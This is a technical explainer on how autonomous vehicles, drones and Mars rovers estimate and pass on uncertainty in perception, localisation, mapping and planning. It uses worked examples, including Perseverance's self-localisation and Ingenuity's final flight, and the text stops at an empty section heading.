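# How self-driving vehicles and robots represent uncertainty, from perception to control, in mapped and unmapped environments

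## How the pipeline works and where uncertainty enters

A self-driving vehicle estimates where it is, what is nearby and what other road users will do next, and each estimate is wrong by some amount. Engineers try to reduce these errors. They can also attach a description of the likely error to each estimate and pass both from one part of the software to the next, which they call propagation. Robotaxis are the best-known self-driving vehicles, and off-road vehicles, drones and planetary craft rely on much of the same engineering.

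Most of that software forms a pipeline of five stages: perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) group these stages into a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting, in which each movement changes what the sensors pick up next. Some newer systems replace several stages with a single neural network that maps sensor data straight to motion. This makes the stages harder to separate, but Gammelli and colleagues argue that the vehicle still needs each of the abilities to some degree.

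### One laser pulse on its way to the steering

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a junction where another car is waiting 40 m ahead. The self-driving car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, fires a pulse, and the echo returns after about 267 nanoseconds. Half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the range. The output is one point, a distance in a known direction, and it already contains error from the timing electronics and perhaps from rain.

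Perception receives this point with thousands of others, plus camera images, and outputs objects, in this case a box with a position, a size, a heading and the label "car". Localisation runs alongside perception and computes the vehicle's own pose (its position and heading) from satellite positioning, motion sensors, wheel rotation and a match against a map. The lidar measured the other car relative to the sensor, so placing that car in a lane on the map also requires the pose, and errors in both the lidar measurement and the pose affect the result.

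Prediction produces possible future paths for each tracked object. Planning combines these paths with the vehicle's pose and the free space around it to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and keeps correcting them as the measured motion departs from the plan.

In practice, the stages run at the same time but at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone that detects objects about 30 times a second, plans about 10 times a second and corrects its flight about 200 times a second, while its three-dimensional map updates only twice a second. The planner may therefore use a map that is half a second old. At 10 m/s, the drone flies 5 m in that time, so the age of an estimate adds to its error.

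### Distributions, covariance and belief

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the values a quantity might have. For the waiting car's distance, it might be a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on 40 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. About 95% of the probability then lies between 39.8 m and 40.2 m. The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

The error in a position estimate usually differs by direction, and a covariance matrix records these differences. If the estimate of the other car's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m along the road and 0.1 m across it, the diagonal entries are the variances, 0.25 and 0.01 m². The off-diagonal entries record how the errors vary together. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot's wheels slip more the farther it drives, so a larger forward movement tends to come with a larger sideways one, and the covariance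 between the two is positive.

A belief is a probability distribution over whatever the vehicle does not know for certain, given every command and measurement so far. The standard way to update it is the Bayes filter, which alternates two steps. Here x is the state (say, the robot's position), u is the command, z is the measurement and t is the time step.

Predict: pred(xₜ) = ∫ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ) · bel(xₜ₋₁) dxₜ₋₁

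Correct: bel(xₜ) = η · p(zₜ | xₜ) · pred(xₜ)

The predict step computes where the command could have carried the robot from each position it might have been in, then adds up the results, weighted by the probability of each starting position. The correct step multiplies the probability of each candidate position by the probability of the actual measurement if the robot were there. The constant η rescales the resulting probabilities so that they sum to one.

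The textbook's example is a robot in a hallway. It starts near the 2 m mark and is told to move 0.5 m forward, a movement it makes with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the starting position also had a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the predicted belief centres on 2.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.14 m, since variances add. A range sensor with a standard deviation of 0.05 m then measures 2.4 m to the next door, which the map places at 4.9 m. This implies a position of 2.5 m, matching the prediction, and the belief's standard deviation falls to 0.047 m. If the sensor had measured 2.3 m, implying a position of 2.6 m, the corrected belief would have centred on 2.59 m, closer to the measurement than to the prediction because the sensor is more precise. When all the uncertainties are bell curves, this arithmetic is the Kalman filter, which is widely used for vehicle localisation. In a hallway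 full of identical doors, the belief can have several peaks until further readings distinguish between the possible positions.

### Noisy readings, wrong models and unobserved places

Both steps of the filter rely on assumed models of how the vehicle moves and how the sensor errs. If the models and readings imply a narrow belief, the filter computes one even when the models are wrong. It is therefore important to distinguish three problems that people often group together as "uncertainty".

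Measurement noise is the mildest of these sources of uncertainty. Random errors scatter around the true value, so averaging reduces them. If a single reading has a standard deviation of 5 cm, the mean of a hundred independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm.

More readings can make a filter overconfident if its error model is wrong. Suppose all those readings are also 10 cm too long because the sensor is mounted slightly out of place. The average is still 10 cm off, but a filter that assumes errors centred on zero reports an uncertainty of 0.5 cm, a twentieth of the actual error. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls such systematic errors hazardous for this reason. The shape of the error model can also be wrong. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a sonar that overestimates the distance to a surface with unusual reflections, so that the true distribution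 of errors is lopsided with two peaks instead of a bell curve.

Some mistakes are in the list of possibilities itself. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term ontological uncertainty for doubt about whether a model has the right variables and categories. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberate, small-scale test of this problem. Its tracker assumes that another vehicle will go straight, turn left or turn right, but in the test it had to track a robot that zigzagged. The probabilities swung back and forth among the three manoeuvres, which kept the estimated risk high, and the controlled vehicle waited until it could cross safely. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single scenario, and the method does not guarantee that a missing category will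 make the vehicle hesitate. If the robot's behaviour had resembled one of the three manoeuvres, the tracker would have made a wrong prediction with high confidence.

Places the vehicle has never observed are another problem, because it has no readings of them to average or misinterpret. It has only prior expectations to rely on until a sensor has a view of the place.

### Aleatoric, epistemic and the pedestrian behind the van

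Researchers often divide uncertainty into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the measurements, such as blur in a night-time image, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as when a vehicle type is absent from its training set, and more or better data could reduce it.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the modeller's choices. In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of 186 studies, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) count changeable weather as aleatoric when it reflects real variability and as epistemic when engineers have modelled or tested it inadequately. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even uncertainty about a coin toss becomes epistemic once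 someone could measure the coin's full physical state.

A pedestrian may or may not be standing behind a parked van. More training data would sharpen the estimate of how often people stand behind parked vans, so that part of the uncertainty is epistemic. But it wouldn't reveal whether someone is behind this van. That part is aleatoric by the definitions above, because the measurements lack the information. The car can still reduce it by creeping forward half a metre and looking, so "irreducible", which many authors also call aleatoric uncertainty, is the wrong word here. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibration (the agreement between stated uncertainty and actual error), notes more generally that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

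Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the difficulty goes beyond loose wording. In Young's example, all the training data come from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips. The task is to predict the outcome in a second region, where it equals a hidden bit that the first region's data do not reveal. The usual mathematical measure classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, yet unlimited data from the first region would not reduce it, while one observation from the second would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more of the same data would reduce and the kind that only data from a different source would reduce. The van example fits the second kind, but only informally, because the theorem concerns a hidden quantity behind a whole data set, while the pedestrian's presence is specific to one moment on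 one street. For a vehicle, this division is more useful than the two old labels because it separates a reason to collect more training data from a reason to slow down and get a better view.

The Bayes filter handles the van correctly only if its sensor model accounts for what the van hides. Suppose the belief that someone is behind the van starts at 5%. While the van blocks the view, the camera will detect nobody whether or not a person is there, so the belief should stay at 5%. A model that ignores the blocked view and assumes a 90% chance of detection would cut the belief to about 0.5% after a single frame. That drop is justified only once the car draws level with the space and the camera has a clear view of it, because the 90% is then realistic.

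*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that avoids ruling out a pedestrian who may still be hidden. Its belief consists of many weighted hypotheses, each with a variable that is 1 if the pedestrian exists and 0 if not. In some hypotheses, the pedestrian walks out into view. When the sensors detect nobody, an ordinary update would lower the weight of these hypotheses and gradually erase the pedestrian. The system instead moves the imagined pedestrian back to the starting point for as long as that point stays hidden. Strictly, a pedestrian who has not yet emerged is slightly less likely to exist than before, so the reset errs towards caution. In a few selected traffic scenes, *Navigation under uncertainty* (2024) shows a car's beliefs about people behind parked vehicles shrinking and then mostly vanishing as it drives past.

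### Known, partially known and unknown environments

Environments are classified separately by the prior map, meaning any map made before the drive. An environment is known if the vehicle's prior map is complete and correct in everything the task requires, partially known if the map is incomplete, coarse or out of date, and unknown if there is no prior map. These classes describe only the map the vehicle starts with, not what it can see during the drive. For example, a van can hide a pedestrian in a perfectly mapped city, and a rover without a map may have a clear view of the ground ahead.

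*MRPB 1.0* (2020), a benchmark for robot motion planners, shows the difference between the first two classes. Planners drive through a simulated office, first with a complete map and then with a 13.0 by 7.7 m block of it marked "unknown". *To Explore or Not to Explore* (2022) instead defines partial knowledge by the connections between regions. The robot knows every region and what is in it, but learns which regions it can move to next only when it reaches a region. In both cases, the robot has a record of what it doesn't know. An out-of-date map is harder to deal with because its errors look the same as its correct entries.

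For unknown environments, *CORE Planner* (2026) divides the robot's belief into obstacle, free and unknown space. *FARE* (2026), an exploration method, starts with the whole area unknown and marks cells as free or occupied when they come within lidar range. Without a map, the car in *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) must estimate the road's curve from camera images and steer by that estimate, so the line it tries to follow is also uncertain.

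### When stages pass on only their best guesses

The 2026 survey of sensors gives a hypothetical example of how a small fault can cause errors throughout the pipeline. The camera has turned by 1 degree relative to the lidar, and nobody has noticed. At a range of 100 m, this shifts a point sideways by 100 × tan(1°), or about 1.75 m, which is roughly half the width of a lane. The camera detects a pedestrian, and the software pairs that detection with lidar points from something else. The tracker then computes a wrong position with a small covariance, the predictor derives a narrow range of future paths from it, and the planner accepts a gap in traffic that it should have rejected.

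Passing uncertainty from one stage to the next helps only if some stage represents the fault to begin with. In the example, the covariance is already wrong when it leaves the tracker, so a predictor that passed it on faithfully would pass on a false number. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* attributes the problem to intermediate stages that fail to pass on the sensors' reduced reliability, which is only partly right. The survey also recommends one way to represent the fault, which is to treat the angle between camera and lidar as another unknown to estimate during the drive.

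Dropping a correct description of uncertainty can also make a manoeuvre look safer than it is, and a formula from Xu and colleagues gives a rough measure of the effect. They estimate the probability of collision as 1 − Φ(d/σ), where d is the expected clearance between two vehicles, σ is the combined standard deviation of their positions along the line between them, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the clearance is 1 m and the standard deviations are 0.4 m for the car's own position and 0.3 m for the other car's, σ is 0.5 m and the probability of collision is 2.3%, above the 1% limit that Xu and colleagues set. If localisation passes on the car's position without its uncertainty, σ falls to 0.3 m and the probability falls to 0.04%, so the manoeuvre is accepted. If both positions are passed on only as best guesses, σ is zero and any clearance counts as safe.

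Xu and colleagues also tested the effect in simulation, with two vehicles at a junction without traffic lights. Their full pipeline passes on a probability for each manoeuvre, a covariance for each predicted path and a covariance for the car's own position. It had no collisions in 100 trials, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. They then altered one source of uncertainty at a time:

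| Change to the pipeline | Collisions in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A manoeuvre picked at random and treated as certain | 29 |
| Predicted paths replaced by straight lines at constant speed | 9 |
| Near-perfect position measurements, hence smaller covariances | 5 |

The 29 collisions reflect the harm from false certainty more than from missing information, because the randomly picked manoeuvre was wrong two-thirds of the time. Xu and colleagues explain the odd result in the last row by saying that the pipeline underestimated the risk and left too little room to brake. But if the positions were near-perfect, the smaller covariances were correct, and the wider ones in the full pipeline may have been compensating for another error that nobody had modelled.

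It is hard to establish from published work how often real systems discard uncertainty estimates. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers mostly estimated uncertainty in perception and that later stages usually ignored it. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still described such estimates as mainly a diagnostic, rarely used in planning or control. Arnez and colleagues passed uncertainty from perception to control in a simulated drone that flies through a ring of gates. The drone's perception network produces 32 slightly different interpretations of each camera image, and five control networks respond to each one. The spread of the resulting 160 proposed commands reflects the uncertainty in both stages. The drone flew slightly better with this method, but it followed the average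 of the proposed commands, so a wide spread did not by itself make it slow down.

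## Knowing where the vehicle is, with and without a map

The collision estimates above took the car's own position uncertainty as given. Localisation produces that figure, usually by combining odometry with position fixes. Odometry adds up the vehicle's movements, using wheel rotation, motion sensors or successive camera images. It needs no map, but the error in each measured movement adds to the total. A position fix comes from satellites or from matching sensor data to a map, and its error does not depend on how far the vehicle has driven. However, map matching only works if the vehicle recognises something on the map. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* lists Kalman-type filters and factor graphs as the usual ways for road vehicles to combine these sources. Particle filters handle some cases that neither of those methods can.

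### Bell curves, samples and linked constraints

A Kalman filter stores the belief as a mean and a covariance. For a car on flat ground, whose pose is two coordinates and a heading, this takes nine numbers. The arithmetic is exact only if movements and measurements depend linearly on the pose, which stops being true as soon as the car turns. The extended Kalman filter therefore replaces each nonlinear relationship with its tangent at the current estimate. This works well only while the estimate is close to the true pose.

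A single bell curve has one peak, so it cannot express "in one corridor or the other". Suppose a robot switches on in a building with two identical corridors 20 m apart, and its readings fit both equally well. The bell curve with the correct mean and variance has a standard deviation of about 10 m and peaks halfway between the corridors, where the robot certainly is not. Starting the filter in one corridor is no better, because its estimate is then narrow but 20 m from the truth half the time.

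A particle filter represents the belief with a set of samples, each a complete guess at the pose. With 1,000 samples, about 500 would lie in each corridor. After a movement, the filter shifts every sample by the commanded motion plus a random error. It then weights each sample by the probability of getting the actual reading from that pose, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. If the reading is ten times as probable in corridor A as in B, about 91% of the samples end up in A. The other 9% allow the filter to recover if the robot is in B.

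This method can fail because it uses a limited number of samples. A place with a 1% probability gets none of 100 random samples about 37% of the time, and a filter with no sample near the true pose cannot recover from the samples it has. The number of samples needed also grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Ten values for each unknown make 1,000 combinations for a car's three-number pose, but a million for the six numbers that describe a drone's position and orientation. The planner must receive the samples themselves, because their average is the same impossible point between the corridors.

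A factor graph keeps the history instead. Its unknowns are the vehicle's past poses, often together with the positions of landmarks, and each measurement is a link between the unknowns it involves. Odometry links each pose to the next, and a landmark sighting links a pose to a landmark. The software then looks for the poses and landmark positions that minimise

Σᵢ rᵢ² / σᵢ²

where rᵢ is the mismatch between measurement i and the candidate solution, and σᵢ is that measurement's standard deviation. Because the graph retains old measurements, it can correct a pose from several minutes ago and recompute the tangents there. Faraci, Camurri and colleagues (2026), in *UNSEEN*, credit this recomputation for the better accuracy of factor graphs in camera-based navigation, and note that filters scale poorly as the map grows. But they also found that most factor-graph systems do not compute or keep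 covariances after the optimisation, so the planner again receives only a best guess.

The two corridors remain a problem because a standard solver returns only one arrangement of poses. An earlier step has to assign each reading to a corridor, and a wrong assignment creates a false link that distorts the whole trajectory. The software can later delete that link and solve again, whereas a Kalman filter has already merged the bad reading into its mean and covariance and cannot easily remove it.

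### Drift, map fixes and what spoils them

If a vehicle's odometry error on a straight road has a standard deviation of 0.1 m for each metre driven, and the errors are independent from one metre to the next, their variances add. After 100 m, the variance is 100 × 0.01 = 1 m², so the standard deviation is 1.0 m.

Now add a map fix with a standard deviation of 0.2 m after every metre. If P is the variance just after a fix, the next metre raises it to P + 0.01 and the next fix lowers it again. It settles where the two effects balance:

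1/P = 1/(P + 0.01) + 1/0.04

The solution is P = 0.0156 m², or a standard deviation of 0.125 m. The uncertainty settles at this value within about five metres of driving and stays there for as long as the vehicle keeps recognising the map, whether it drives 100 m or 100 km. The position estimate is more accurate than any single fix because odometry carries information forward from earlier fixes.

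Both figures assume that errors are independent and average to zero. The table compares the standard deviation the filter computes with the typical (root-mean-square) error, both when that assumption holds and when it fails.

| Case | Computed by the filter | Typical actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Odometry alone for 100 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| The same, with every metre measured 2 cm too long | 1.0 m | 2.2 m |
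| Map fix every metre | 0.125 m | 0.125 m |
| The same, with every metre measured 2 cm too long | 0.125 m | 0.13 m |
| Map fix every metre, each 0.3 m off in the same direction | 0.125 m | 0.32 m |
| One wrong match, 2 m off, after 100 m of odometry alone | 0.20 m | 1.9 m |

An under-inflated tyre could cause the 2 cm bias. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of distance, while the error from a bias grows in proportion to distance. After 1 km without fixes, the filter would compute a standard deviation of 3.2 m, but the bias alone would have added 20 m of error. A constant heading error acts the same way, except that the vehicle strays sideways. Regular map fixes keep the total error from the 2 cm bias to about 3 cm, but they can't correct a bias in the fixes themselves, such as one from a misplaced map.

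A filter can screen out wrong matches by comparing each fix with the position it predicted. This check is weakest after a long stretch without a fix, when the vehicle most needs one. With a fix every metre, the fix and the prediction should differ by about 0.26 m, so the filter can discard a match that is 2 m off. After 100 m without a fix, a difference of about 1 m is normal, and the same wrong match looks plausible. The filter accepts it, moves the estimate 1.9 m in the wrong direction and cuts the estimate's standard deviation from 1.0 m to 0.20 m.

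A fixed map also becomes less useful over time, because the surroundings change and become harder to recognise. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of maintaining the map for a robot that repeats a route a person has taught it. Replacing the map with the latest view after every run keeps it current, but each new map includes the small position error of the run that produced it, so the errors accumulate. In experiments over three months, the strategies that worked best modelled cyclic changes in appearance and predicted which features would be visible at a given time.

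### Building the map while using it

A vehicle without a prior map has to build one and find its place in it at the same time, which is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The vehicle places each new landmark on the map by measuring from its own estimated position, so new landmarks cannot reduce the error already in that estimate. This error, called drift, continues to accumulate until the vehicle recognises a place from earlier in the drive, which is known as closing a loop.

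Suppose the vehicle from the worked example drives a 100 m circuit. When it returns, it recognises its starting point and measures its position relative to it with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, but odometry puts it 2 m away. Along the direction of that discrepancy, optimising a factor graph assigns 96% of the error to odometry and spreads the correction over the circuit, at about 1.9 cm per metre. The standard deviation of the final pose falls from 1.0 m to 0.2 m. The pose halfway round improves less, from 0.71 m to 0.51 m, because 50 m of odometry separates it from the starting point in either direction. If the vehicle has mistaken a similar-looking place for its starting point, the same calculation spreads a false correction through the whole map.

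SLAM also makes errors in the map and in the vehicle's position depend on each other. Say the vehicle's position has a standard deviation of 1.0 m when it measures a rock 5 m ahead to within 0.05 m. The rock's position on the map is then uncertain by about 1.0 m too, but almost all of that is the vehicle's own error. If the vehicle is really a metre further north than it estimates, so is the rock. The covariance between them is 1.0 m², and the variance of the distance between them is

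1.0 + 1.0025 − 2 × 1.0 = 0.0025 m²

which is a standard deviation of 0.05 m, as it should be.

Software that drops the covariance overestimates the uncertainty in the distance to the rock, computing it as 1.4 m, so the planner may reject a safe gap. The software can also underestimate the uncertainty in the vehicle's position. If it later treats the rock as an independent landmark, it counts the vehicle's old error as new evidence. After a hundred more observations of the rock, the filter would compute a position uncertainty of 0.1 m, while the actual error would still be about 1 m.

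Only the 0.05 m relative uncertainty matters for avoiding the rock. The global position estimate can be poor as long as the vehicle detected the rock recently and from nearby. If the vehicle loses sight of the rock and drives the 5 m to it on odometry, the relative uncertainty grows to 0.23 m, still far below 1 m. Global position matters when the goal or a hazard exists only as coordinates on a map.

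### Perseverance's position on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover depends on both relative and global position. It detects rocks with its own cameras, but human planners also mark dangerous areas on a map made from orbit, and the rover can avoid those areas only if it knows where it is on the map. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash et al., 2024) describes how the rover enlarges these keep-out zones as its position uncertainty grows. During a 655.8 m drive over three Martian days, the uncertainty rose from zero to 32.92 m. On another drive, the enlarged zones closed a narrow corridor and the rover stopped early. *Censible* (Nash, Dwight et al., 2024) uses this incident to motivate a method for determining the rover's position automatically.

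Until 2026, mapping specialists on Earth located the Perseverance rover by matching its panorama to orbital images, then sent back its position, which could take a day or more. The rover first did this itself in regular operations on 2 February 2026, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), an announcement by JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates it.

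The rover first observes the sun to determine its heading, leaving only two coordinates to find. It then takes a panorama, typically of five stereo pairs, computes the shape of the ground from them and redraws the scene as if from above, on the same 25 cm grid as the orbital map. The software slides this overhead view across the part of the map where the rover might be. With a search radius of 30 m, it tries 240 × 240 = 57,600 positions. At each one, it compares the terrain heights and a simplified version of the images, which records only whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its eight neighbours. This simplification makes the comparison much less sensitive to differences in sunlight and exposure between the two sets of images.

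The simplified images were crucial. At 264 past stops, the method differed from the human specialists' positions by 0.36 m on average and never by more than 1.07 m. Two older measures of image similarity were wrong by more than 5 m at 225 and 216 of those stops, respectively. Most of their matches would have been false fixes, which make an estimate wrong while lowering its stated uncertainty. The human positions are accurate only to about 0.5 m, and 264 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. That possible failure rate, though low for a laboratory benchmark, is why the rover does not accept a match without further checks.

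Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe those checks in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*. The matching runs on a commercial phone processor that the rover carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. Some of the processor's memory cells no longer hold their values reliably, so the rover runs the computation at least twice and accepts the answer only if the results agree to within 10 cm. Repeating the computation catches memory faults but not a match to the wrong, similar-looking terrain, because every run uses the same images. Minimum confidence scores and a limit on the size of the correction provide some protection against these false matches.

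After a 159 m drive on 2 February, the fix moved the rover's estimated position by 1.27 m and reduced its uncertainty radius from 8.4 m to 1.5 m. The 8.4 m radius was about 5% of the distance driven, as was the 32.92 m radius on the longer drive. Independent errors would have grown only with the square root of distance, to about 17 m on the longer drive. The rover's uncertainty therefore grows as if a constant bias were accumulating, which is the safer assumption. The 8.4 m radius was far larger than necessary on 2 February, but a single drive cannot establish whether 5% is too much. If keep-out zones on both sides of a 20 m corridor widened by 5% of the distance driven, they would close it after about 200 m.

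### Choosing a route for the fixes it offers

Perseverance takes its fix after driving. A planner can also choose the route itself so that the vehicle will be able to recognise where it is. The general framework for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states, the actions, the probability of each next state, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward. Because the vehicle never knows its state for certain, it has to choose actions according to its belief b:

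V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σ_z P(z | b, a) · V(b′) ]

V(b) is the best total reward the vehicle can expect from belief b, R is the expected immediate reward of action a, and γ discounts later rewards. The sum runs over every possible observation z, and b′ is the belief after that action and observation. A detour to look at a landmark may take time, but it has value in this equation if the sharper belief leads to better actions later.

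Most vehicles cannot compute exact solutions. With five actions and ten possible observations per step, looking ten steps ahead produces about 10¹⁷ branches. One common shortcut is to assume that each future observation will be the most likely one. Each reading then matches the prediction, so the planned mean stays on the planned path and the readings change only the covariance. In a Kalman filter with a linear model, the covariance depends on which measurements the vehicle gets and how precise they are, not on their values. The planner can therefore calculate it before the vehicle moves, just as the 0.125 m in the worked example was calculated without any readings.

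The planner still has to predict what the sensors will detect along each route, normally from a map. *BLT* (Preston-Krebs, Goudar and Barfoot, 2026) uses a detailed three-dimensional model of the site. At each candidate position, its planner simulates a lidar scan and calculates how precisely the vehicle could be located from it. A scan of a long smooth wall gives the vehicle's distance from the wall precisely but its position along the wall poorly, so the planner uses the standard deviation in the less certain direction. It then requires the clearance from obstacles to be at least the vehicle's radius plus a multiple of that standard deviation.

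A detour can be worthwhile if it reduces a robot's position uncertainty enough for it to use a narrow corridor. In two dimensions, a margin of about 2.45 standard deviations contains the robot's true position with 95% probability, and the robot's radius is added to that margin. A robot with a radius of 0.5 m therefore needs 2.95 m of clearance when the standard deviation is 1.0 m, but only 0.81 m when it is 0.125 m, which would let it drive down the middle of a corridor 2 m wide. In an example from Preston-Krebs and colleagues, the robot first passes close enough to a building to reduce its uncertainty, and can then take a narrow corridor on a shorter path. They ran their planner and three rival methods 8,000 times in all on 16 simulated or reconstructed sites, and their planner found a first solution sooner on most of the sites. The tests evaluated only the planning, not whether a real robot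 would get the position fixes that the planner predicted. Those predictions leave out surprises, such as a parked lorry that hides the building.

Planners also use different criteria for a good view. *GFM-Planner* (2025) scores each pose by how well the shape of the surroundings would constrain a lidar match. *SCREP* (2025) turns a drone's camera towards points whose positions a neural network can estimate reliably. In simulation, this reduced position error by 15.0% compared with pointing the camera in the direction of flight. It reduced position error by only 4.9%, but orientation error by 38.6%, compared with an otherwise identical planner that treated all points as equally reliable.

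### Planning where there is no map

In an unknown environment, the planner cannot simulate future scans, so one option is to assume that the vehicle will get no position fixes. *Online Mapping and Motion Planning under Uncertainty for Safe Navigation* (Pairet, Hernández and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that makes this assumption. It builds a map and plans over it at the same time, while accounting for errors in position, motion and the map.

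Their vehicle divides its surroundings into small local maps, starting a new one before much drift can build up. Each map is a grid that stores the probability that each cell is blocked. The system assumes that position errors exist only between local maps, not within them. Before planning, it predicts where the vehicle will be when the next plan takes effect, expresses every local map relative to that pose, and blurs each map according to how uncertain its relative position is. Older maps become hazy, but recent ones stay sharp even if the vehicle's global position is poorly known, because their position errors are correlated with the vehicle's, as in the rock example.

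The planner has 1.5 seconds per cycle. It spends 0.3 seconds on a rough path and the rest on a tree of movements that the vehicle can physically make. The uncertainty in the vehicle's position grows along each movement. The planner computes the probability of collision from the overlap between the probability distribution over the vehicle's position and the blurred map, and rejects any state where it exceeds a limit. It also rejects states from which the vehicle could not stop before a collision. If new readings invalidate part of the current plan, the vehicle carries out the part that is still safe while the planner looks for another route.

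Pairet and colleagues tested an earlier, two-dimensional version on an underwater vehicle that had to get past a breakwater through one of several 4 m gaps. In simulation, the vehicle succeeded in 19 of 20 runs past the breakwater and all 20 through a canyon. It also succeeded in all five sea trials, where the sonar was noisier and waves and currents made it follow its path less closely. Five successes are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%, so they cannot confirm a safety limit of a few per cent. The evidence for the newer, three-dimensional version is weaker. A simulated drone flew through a 40 m tunnel and a narrow stairwell without any position fixes, but the paper gives no success rate.

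The method's guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary and that local sensor readings are exact. The collision probability excludes cells the vehicle has never observed. The planner avoids gaps that are too narrow for its uncertainty, but because it assumes that no fixes will come, it does not favor routes with good landmarks, which could reduce that uncertainty.

Faraci and colleagues do plan for this, using only a front-facing camera on a drone. Their system estimates a sparse map and the drone's poses six times a second, keeps the covariances from its factor graph, and chooses trajectories that make progress while improving the next estimates. It relies on the landmarks it has found so far instead of a prior map. Their planner improved estimation accuracy over existing methods by 45% in the best case and completed every task, in simulation and in real flights. *Perception-Aware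 Autonomous Exploration in Feature-Limited Environments* (2026) applies a related idea to exploration by choosing both the next destination and the camera's direction so that trackable features stay in view. Older exploration methods instead chose between covering new ground and returning to a known place to close a loop.

A robot can know its position without knowing what the obstacles around it are. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) gives each map cell a set of possible labels, such as "tree", "human" and "free space", and plans for all of them. Its planner completed more missions than planners that ignored map uncertainty or did not calibrate it, but its paths were longer.

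### Ingenuity's last flight

All these planners need terrain with recognisable features, and some terrain has very few. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes plains and dunes on Mars where a rover's visual odometry drifts or fails completely because the sand has no texture. Rover operators deal with this by pointing the camera mast at ground with more texture. Ingenuity, the small helicopter that arrived on Mars with Perseverance, navigated with a fixed camera that pointed straight down.

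Ingenuity's navigation software was an extended Kalman filter. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) reports that it estimated position, velocity, orientation and the biases of the motion sensors. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) explains that the helicopter corrected its drift by comparing features in the current image with features from recent images, which served as temporary landmarks. This is odometry, which doesn't use a global map. Verma and colleagues report position errors of up to 13% of the flight distance in complex terrain, and people on Earth corrected these errors after each flight. Sideways speed mattered more than position for a safe landing, and the filter also estimated it from the movement of those features.

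Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop over steep and nearly featureless sand ripples. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered and began its descent after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had lost contact with Earth. Photographs indicate that it was moving sideways at high speed when it landed. In the most likely scenario, it hit the slope of a ripple and tilted so abruptly that the loads snapped all four rotor blades.

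Twelve seconds is a long time to rely on motion sensors alone. If the estimated tilt were wrong by 1 degree, the software would count part of Martian gravity as a sideways acceleration of about 0.065 m/s², producing a speed error of nearly 0.8 m/s over 12 seconds. This calculation is only an illustration, since the investigators did not attribute the crash to a particular tilt error. But the error would exceed the sideways speed at which the helicopter was designed to land. SpaceNews, a trade publication that covered the investigators' briefing in December 2024, reported that the previous flight had landed at about 2.5 m/s sideways, five times the design speed, which implies a design speed of about 0.5 m/s.

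That previous landing was an emergency landing after similar trouble, and chief engineer Travis Brown said the navigation system had already been "starting to struggle" on the flight before it. The investigators named degraded navigation over bland terrain as the root cause, possibly together with steep slopes. They could not rule out that fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 had weakened the blades, or that the blades broke just before touchdown. Neither JPL nor SpaceNews reports what uncertainty the filter computed in those last seconds, so it is unclear whether that figure reflected how poor the speed estimate had become. A better estimate of the uncertainty would have helped little by then, because the helicopter was already above the ripples and had to come down somewhere. The earlier decision to fly into terrain where its camera had so little to track mattered most.

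## Free, occupied and never-observed space

Landmarks help a vehicle work out its position, but they don't show where the space between them is free. The vehicle needs a record of this before it can move, and the record should distinguish space the sensors have found clear from space they have never observed. The usual record is an occupancy grid, which Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced in 1985. It divides the surroundings into cells (squares on a flat map, or small cubes called voxels in three dimensions) and stores the probability that each cell is occupied.

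*Occupancy Grids* (Elfes, 2013) describes how a perfect range sensor would easily distinguish free, occupied and never-observed space. The occupancy probability would drop to 0 in each cell the beam crosses and rise to 1 in the cell where it stops. The cells beyond would stay at 0.5 because the beam never reached them.

### Adding up noisy readings

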